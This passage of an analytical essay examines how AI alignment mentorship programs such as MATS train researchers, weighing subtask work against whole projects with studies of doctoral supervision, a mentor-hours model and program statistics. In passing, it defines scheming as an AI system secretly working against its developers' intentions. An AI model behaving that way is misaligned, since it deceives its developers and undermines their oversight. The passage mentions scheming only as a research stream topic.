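The coding agent in *TasteVal* already does most of what the probe trainee did, since it takes someone else's plan, runs it and reports the scores. AI is also taking over some design work. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, for about a thirtieth of the cost. Models are weaker at deciding what to pursue. The best one matched the experts on 60% of the *TASTE* pairs, and in *IdeaTaste* models found the directions researchers were taking but rarely the concrete approaches. The organizations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, so training someone only to carry out subtasks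 prepares them for a shrinking set of jobs. Doing some subtasks is still useful, because somebody has to notice when an agent's work is wrong. The interviewees said senior engineers catch badly designed AI code, while junior ones often accept it. A newcomer might therefore build one probe by hand, then let an agent run it on the twelve datasets and use the time saved to work out what to test next.

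## What training whole researchers costs supervisors and mentorship programs

Many supervisors don't let trainees choose their own research questions, even if the trainees need the practice, partly because the burden of that practice falls on the supervisors.

### Supervisors pay early and trainees gain later

Shibayama studied 162 Japanese life-science professors and their 791 doctoral students. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. The professor shares the early loss because the students' papers are also the laboratory's papers, but the student usually works somewhere else by the time the benefits appear. Professors can therefore have a reason to withhold autonomy even when they know it is good for a student.

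The early loss comes from giving up an efficient division of labor, in which the experienced person plans the work and the beginner carries it out. A supervisor who plans the probe project, for example, won't waste three weeks tuning the layer.

A similar survey, which Wang and Shibayama used to study creativity, gives a rough idea of the size of the early loss and later gain. The correlation between a student's autonomy and the number of papers they published was −0.08 during the doctorate and +0.12 once they had a faculty post. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy corresponds to roughly a tenth of a paper fewer over the whole doctorate and a tenth of a paper more in each later year in which the person published. The student would make up the difference after a year or two as a faculty member. These are raw correlations, so differences between fields, supervisors or students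 could account for them.

Professors whose students had more autonomy tended to publish less (a correlation of −0.10). A typical professor published about 30 papers during a student's doctorate, and one standard deviation more autonomy was associated with about two fewer. That would be a noticeable loss if autonomy caused it, but professors with busy laboratories may instead keep more control because they have more work to coordinate.

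Supervisors sometimes get back the effort they put into training. Shibayama found that former students can help a professor by contributing labor or adding to the professor's reputation, but typically when their topics stayed close to the professor's own. A former trainee who still works on deception probes is more useful for the next probe project than one who moved to mathematical theory. So a supervisor who gives trainees whole projects still has a reason to keep the topics narrow, and Shibayama warns that this reduces the diversity of research.

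### Basic and applied laboratories

Sharing the planning doesn't always reduce a laboratory's output. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015), in *Organizational design of University laboratories*, concluded that basic research is more productive when senior and junior people share tasks, while applied research is more productive when they divide them. They also warned that the most productive arrangement may be bad for training.

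The earlier version of the study, the one with the factory comparison, gives detailed figures. The 396 laboratory heads rated how much people of each rank took part in each function. The main analysis covers the 309 laboratories that had at least one doctoral student and one junior researcher (a postdoc or junior faculty member). Shibayama and colleagues compared these ratings with the laboratory's citations per staff member. Converted from logarithms, the differences are roughly as follows:

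| A rise of one point on the three-point scale in... | Basic laboratories | Applied laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Members' part in planning | 52% more citations | 43% more |
| The head's part in experiments and analysis | 59% more | 32% fewer |
| Writing by the head instead of by members | 59% more | 16% more, but not clearly different from zero |

Both kinds of laboratory had more citations when members helped to plan, and the gap between 52% and 43% is well within the margin of error. The two kinds differ more clearly in whether the *head* should do experiments. These figures give an applied laboratory little reason to keep trainees out of planning, unless it cares mainly about the number of papers, which did not increase in applied laboratories when members helped to plan.

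This seems to conflict with Shibayama's finding that autonomy has a short-term cost. One explanation is that "members" include people with doctorates. Laboratories did better when junior researchers had a leading role in planning, but in basic research, they seemed to do slightly worse when doctoral students had a leading role too. One laboratory head described a doctoral student so attached to an unpromising idea that only later publications changed his mind. Another explanation is that members can take part in planning without controlling the plan. Laboratories that involved members in planning also tended to monitor their doctoral students frequently, which takes up the head's time.

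Ability could also explain part of the result. The benefit of members' planning was clear only at the higher-ranked universities, and heads may let members plan because those members are already good at it.

Training conflicts most sharply with output over who writes the papers. Basic research laboratories had higher output when the head wrote them, but trainees need to learn to write papers. Senior heads were more willing to let members write, presumably because a weaker paper wouldn't threaten their jobs, while young heads need publications to keep theirs.

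### Which kind of research alignment resembles

Shibayama and colleagues call research basic if it aims to advance theory and knowledge, and applied if it aims to solve practical problems. By these definitions, agent foundations is basic and building a cybersecurity benchmark is applied. The probe project is harder to classify because its purpose is practical, to produce a working alarm, but Natarajan and colleagues changed their main argument after seeing poor early results.

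In basic research, it makes sense to share the planning because plans keep changing. When an odd score may change the question, it helps if the person who sees it first has a say in what happens next. A trainee can follow a plan that is likely to survive without the project losing much. So the case for sharing the planning in alignment research depends on how often results overturn the plan, whatever the purpose of the work. Even in biology, purpose is only loosely related to how exploratory the work is: the correlation between calling one's research basic and calling it exploratory was 0.23.

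By this standard, much experimental alignment work looks more like basic research than its practical aims suggest. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors of a stream on scheming (when an AI system secretly works against its developers' intentions) say they will set the direction but don't yet know exactly what the project will be. Running a finished test on many models is closer to applied research. A mentor could reasonably specify that work in detail, although the fellow would learn less.

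The comparison is limited because a mistaken plan for a biology experiment may waste months, whereas a fellow may be able to rerun a probe in an afternoon. Letting alignment trainees plan badly therefore wastes less time, though their programs are too short for many repeated mistakes.

### An illustration: six hours a week

A mentor with six hours a week for trainees could guide six people on subtasks for one hour each, or two people on whole projects for three hours each. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

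Let $p$ be the chance that someone trained on subtasks becomes a research lead, and $q$ the chance for someone trained on a whole project. The mentor can expect $6p$ future leads from the first plan and $2q$ from the second, so whole projects produce more leads only if

$$2q > 6p, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 3p$$

If one in ten people trained on subtasks becomes a lead, whole projects need to raise that chance above 30% to produce more leads. If more than a third of people trained on subtasks become leads, whole projects can't produce more, because their success rate would have to exceed 100%. Considering only the number of leads produced, a mentor with very strong applicants should take more of them and assign subtasks.

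But some of these people would have become leads anyway. Let $b$ be a person's chance of becoming a lead without this mentor. The mentor then adds $6(p-b)$ leads with subtasks and $2(q-b)$ with whole projects, and whole projects do better if

$$q > 3p - 2b$$

With $p$ at 10%, the target for $q$ drops from 30% to 20% if $b$ is 5%, and to 14% if $b$ is 8%. This matters for MATS because it prefers applicants who are nearly ready, and they probably have a high $b$. If narrow work stunted people, $p$ would be lower than $b$, so more of the six would become leads if the mentor turned them all away than if the mentor gave them subtasks.

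The calculation includes only future leads. Six people on subtasks may also get more research done this summer, and some may become excellent at running experiments, a skill many employers want.

### When new leads become mentors

Leads who trained on subtasks can mentor others, as can leads who trained on whole projects, so future mentoring doesn't by itself favor whole projects in the long run. If both kinds of lead are equally likely to mentor, and start equally soon, the plan that produces more leads in the first year stays ahead, and its advantage grows.

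The answer changes if people trained on whole projects are ready to mentor sooner. Suppose $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 25%, so one mentor produces 0.6 leads a year with subtasks and 0.5 with whole projects. Half of all leads become mentors, each with six hours a week and the same training plan as their own mentor. Starting with one mentor, the total number of leads would be:

| Years | Whole projects, ready to mentor the next year | Subtasks, ready the next year | Subtasks, ready three years later than that |
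|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 25.6 | 10.0 |

With the three-year delay, assigning whole projects overtakes assigning subtasks in the third year and is well ahead by the tenth, even though $q$ is less than three times $p$. In the very long run, the two plans would grow equally fast if $q$ were only about 18%, instead of 30%.

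Someone who expects advanced AI within two years should care little about the tenth row of mentors. MATS has reasoned similarly. Replying to comments before its summer 2023 program, it said that since summer 2022 it had been trying to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent, given the available mentors and talent. It accepted that slower, more careful growth would make more sense if there were more time.

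Whether new leads make good mentors is uncertain. Research Professional News' *Doctoral students found to be more productive* describes a study of more than 77,000 French doctoral students in science and engineering. The most productive students had supervisors who were productive, mid-career women with relatively little mentoring experience. This is encouraging for new mentors, but students of early-career supervisors did less well, and a fellow who starts mentoring a year after finishing a program is very early in their career.

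New mentors may also copy the kind of training they had, as supervisors did in *Early career training and development of academic independence*. The table is based on the assumption that they always do. In practice, someone trained on subtasks could decide to offer whole projects, and a busy lead trained on whole projects could assign subtasks.

### More mentors, but still about an hour a week

MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors:

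| Program | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The winter figures come from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, which elsewhere gives a count of 23 mentors. The 2025 figures come from Longterm Wiki, and the 2026 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2026*.

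Mentor attention per fellow doesn't seem to have more than tripled between 2023 and 2026, as it would have if each mentor had kept the same number of hours. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, fellows in winter 2024–25 spent about one to two hours a week working with their mentor. MATS now promises at least one hour a week in its *Frequently asked questions*. Many of the newer mentors may have less time to give, and some share the same fellows, so the number of mentors is a poor measure of attention.

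Mentor time also varies by stream. The AI control and cybersecurity streams offer one hour a week by default. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center meet their mentor for at least an hour, and two or three hours is fairly common. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and says they won't debug code.

A mentor who gives a fellow an hour a week for 12 weeks spends 12 hours, while the fellow works 480. In the illustration, an hour was enough only for a subtask, but most of the streams give fellows a whole project, even if the mentor specifies it. Fellows either need less guidance than in the illustration or get it from other people.

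Some of MATS's changes add places without improving the training each person gets, though admitting more people could still produce more leads. When MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, it could afford about 18 more fellows. The stipend has since returned to $40 an hour, or $1,600 for a 40-hour week. In 2026 MATS also began running three programs a year instead of two to expand capacity.

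### Group meetings and second mentors

A group meeting gives several people the same hour. In the agent foundations stream, each fellow has an hour alone with the mentor and joins a two-hour group meeting every week. With four fellows, the mentor spends

$$4 \times 1 + 2 = 6 \text{ hours}$$

and each fellow gets three hours of contact. The mentor in the illustration could therefore give whole projects to four people instead of two. Compared with six people on subtasks, $q$ would need to be only 1.5 times $p$.

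Fellows get less from an hour in a group than from an hour alone with their mentor if most of the group's time goes to other people's projects. But they can learn to choose problems partly by hearing why other people chose theirs, like the trainee in a lab with eight projects. So group meetings can train fellows while letting a mentor supervise more of them, if people discuss decisions and don't just report progress. Nobody appears to have compared MATS fellows who had group meetings with those who met their mentor alone.

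The megastream shares mentors across its projects. Some projects have a primary mentor and co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. Some teams also meet daily without a mentor. In one of the biosecurity streams, a postdoc or doctoral student from the mentor's group gives the fellow feedback roughly every week.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of arrangement improves training. Shibayama and Kobayashi, in *Impact of PhD Supervising Setting*, found that Japanese doctoral students had better careers and were more satisfied when several faculty members supervised them frequently. They recommended second supervisors and expert staff to support the faculty. Feldon and colleagues' finding about postdocs in laboratory discussions also supports this. Extra mentors were not assigned at random in either study, so some of the benefit could come from the departments being well run.

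The Japanese result depended on frequent supervision, so a co-mentor who turns up only twice in ten weeks may not add much training. A fellow could learn a lot from watching two mentors disagree about whether to drop an experiment.

### Research managers

Research managers take over some of the work that doesn't need a senior researcher. At MATS they meet most fellows and mentors every week and help with planning, obstacles and coordination. Fellows can also tell support staff about problems they would hide from a mentor who evaluates them.

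After the winter 2023–24 program, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows and mentors what research management was worth. The median fellow reported gaining ten productive hours and accomplishing 10% more, and valued the help at $1,000. The median mentor reported gaining four hours and valued the help at $3,000.

Saving a mentor four hours over a ten-week program frees 24 minutes a week. That isn't enough to supervise another person properly, even on a subtask, so research managers don't seem to create many extra places by saving mentors' time. Fellows benefit more, but the survey measured productivity, and a fellow can become more productive without getting better at choosing questions.

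Research managers might still improve a fellow's judgment by asking why the next experiment is worth running. A manager who knows little about deception probes can notice when the fellow has no answer, but is less able to notice when the answer is wrong. Among fellows who stayed for a 2024 extension, one credited his research manager with helping him turn crackpot ideas into deeper understanding, while some of the more junior fellows weren't sure how to use a manager.

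### Trying people out before the program

Programs can also save mentors' time by reserving it for the people most likely to benefit. Nanda accepted 30 people into a month-long remote training phase before the winter 2023–24 program and took 10 of them into the main program. For summer 2026, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online phase for about 32 people, again followed by selection.

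Even participants who leave get several weeks of practice. The winter phase ended in a research sprint, and Nanda chose people based on their results. He could therefore watch them do research before committing months to them, and he learns more from that than from an application form. The sprint also helps other mentors, such as Conmy, who interviews participants Nanda doesn't take on.

But most of the saving comes from better selection. If the people who get through would have become leads anyway, the method makes the program's alumni look better without adding many leads to the field. A short sprint may also favor people who execute quickly over those who would develop good taste with more time. Comparing the later careers of people just above and just below Nanda's cutoff would help show how much the main program adds, though with 10 places per cohort, the comparison would need many cohorts.

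MATS said in its winter retrospective that it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because it regarded mentors' time as its limiting constraint. But it also said that a lack of money had kept it from admitting as many people as its mentors wanted. That winter, at least, more funding would have created more places without any new mentors.

### Extensions

Extensions give fellows more months with fewer mentor hours per week. Applicants for the four-month MATS extension that began in April 2024 needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, and MATS accepted 36 of 50. Mentors usually met fellows less often than before, and research managers did more. The extension now lasts six to 12 months, and MATS arranges the funding and accepts about 80% of applicants.

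Of all these methods, a longer program is perhaps the most likely to provide training that a short one can't. Twelve weeks is rarely long enough to find out whether a question was worth asking. A fellow who stays for another year can see how the first project turned out and use what they learned to choose the next one.

Fellows seem to have learned a different part of the job during the 2024 extension. They said they explored ideas during the main program, then used the extension to finish their experiments and write papers. They valued the greater autonomy, and about three-quarters published their results in some form. Finishing a project involves deciding what to claim and when to stop, but gives fellows little practice at choosing a question unless they have time left to start something new.

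There is little evidence about what participants did after the extension. About five months later, MATS got follow-up answers from 18 people. A third were doing independent research, one had co-founded an organization called Decode Research, and three were unemployed. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and then did. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the extra months helped.

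Competition for an extension could also make fellows more cautious in the first 12 weeks. They need a strong project and a mentor's endorsement to stay, which gives them a reason to pick a safe question or do what the mentor suggests. The high acceptance rate should reduce that pressure. MATS could reduce it further by telling fellows that a well-designed project counts as strong even if the result is disappointing.

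### Why mentors take part

Mentors give up research time for this training, much as professors do. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said time spent on one more fellow would slow their own projects. About three-quarters said mentoring took time from the same projects they would otherwise have pursued.

The benefits the mentors reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. On average, they thought their mentoring ability had improved by 18%.

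These reasons favor different assignments. A mentor who mainly wants to advance a particular project may prefer a reliable fellow with a narrow task. If the mentor wants the field to have more good researchers, they benefit when a former fellow leads a team elsewhere, and so have more reason than Shibayama's professors to accept a slower project now. Mentors can have both motives, and the survey doesn't show which one guides their decisions when a deadline is near.

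Employers can also get back some of what they put into training. MATS says that fellows in the megastream often go on to work at organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, which also supply many of its mentors. A mentor whose fellow joins a nearby team gains a colleague who already knows the work, much as the professors Shibayama studied benefited from former students who stayed close to the professors' topics. This gives employers a reason to train people well, but mostly for the research they already do. A mentor has less to gain from a fellow who decides that the team's whole approach is mistaken and leaves to try another, even though that fellow may have learned the most about choosing problems.
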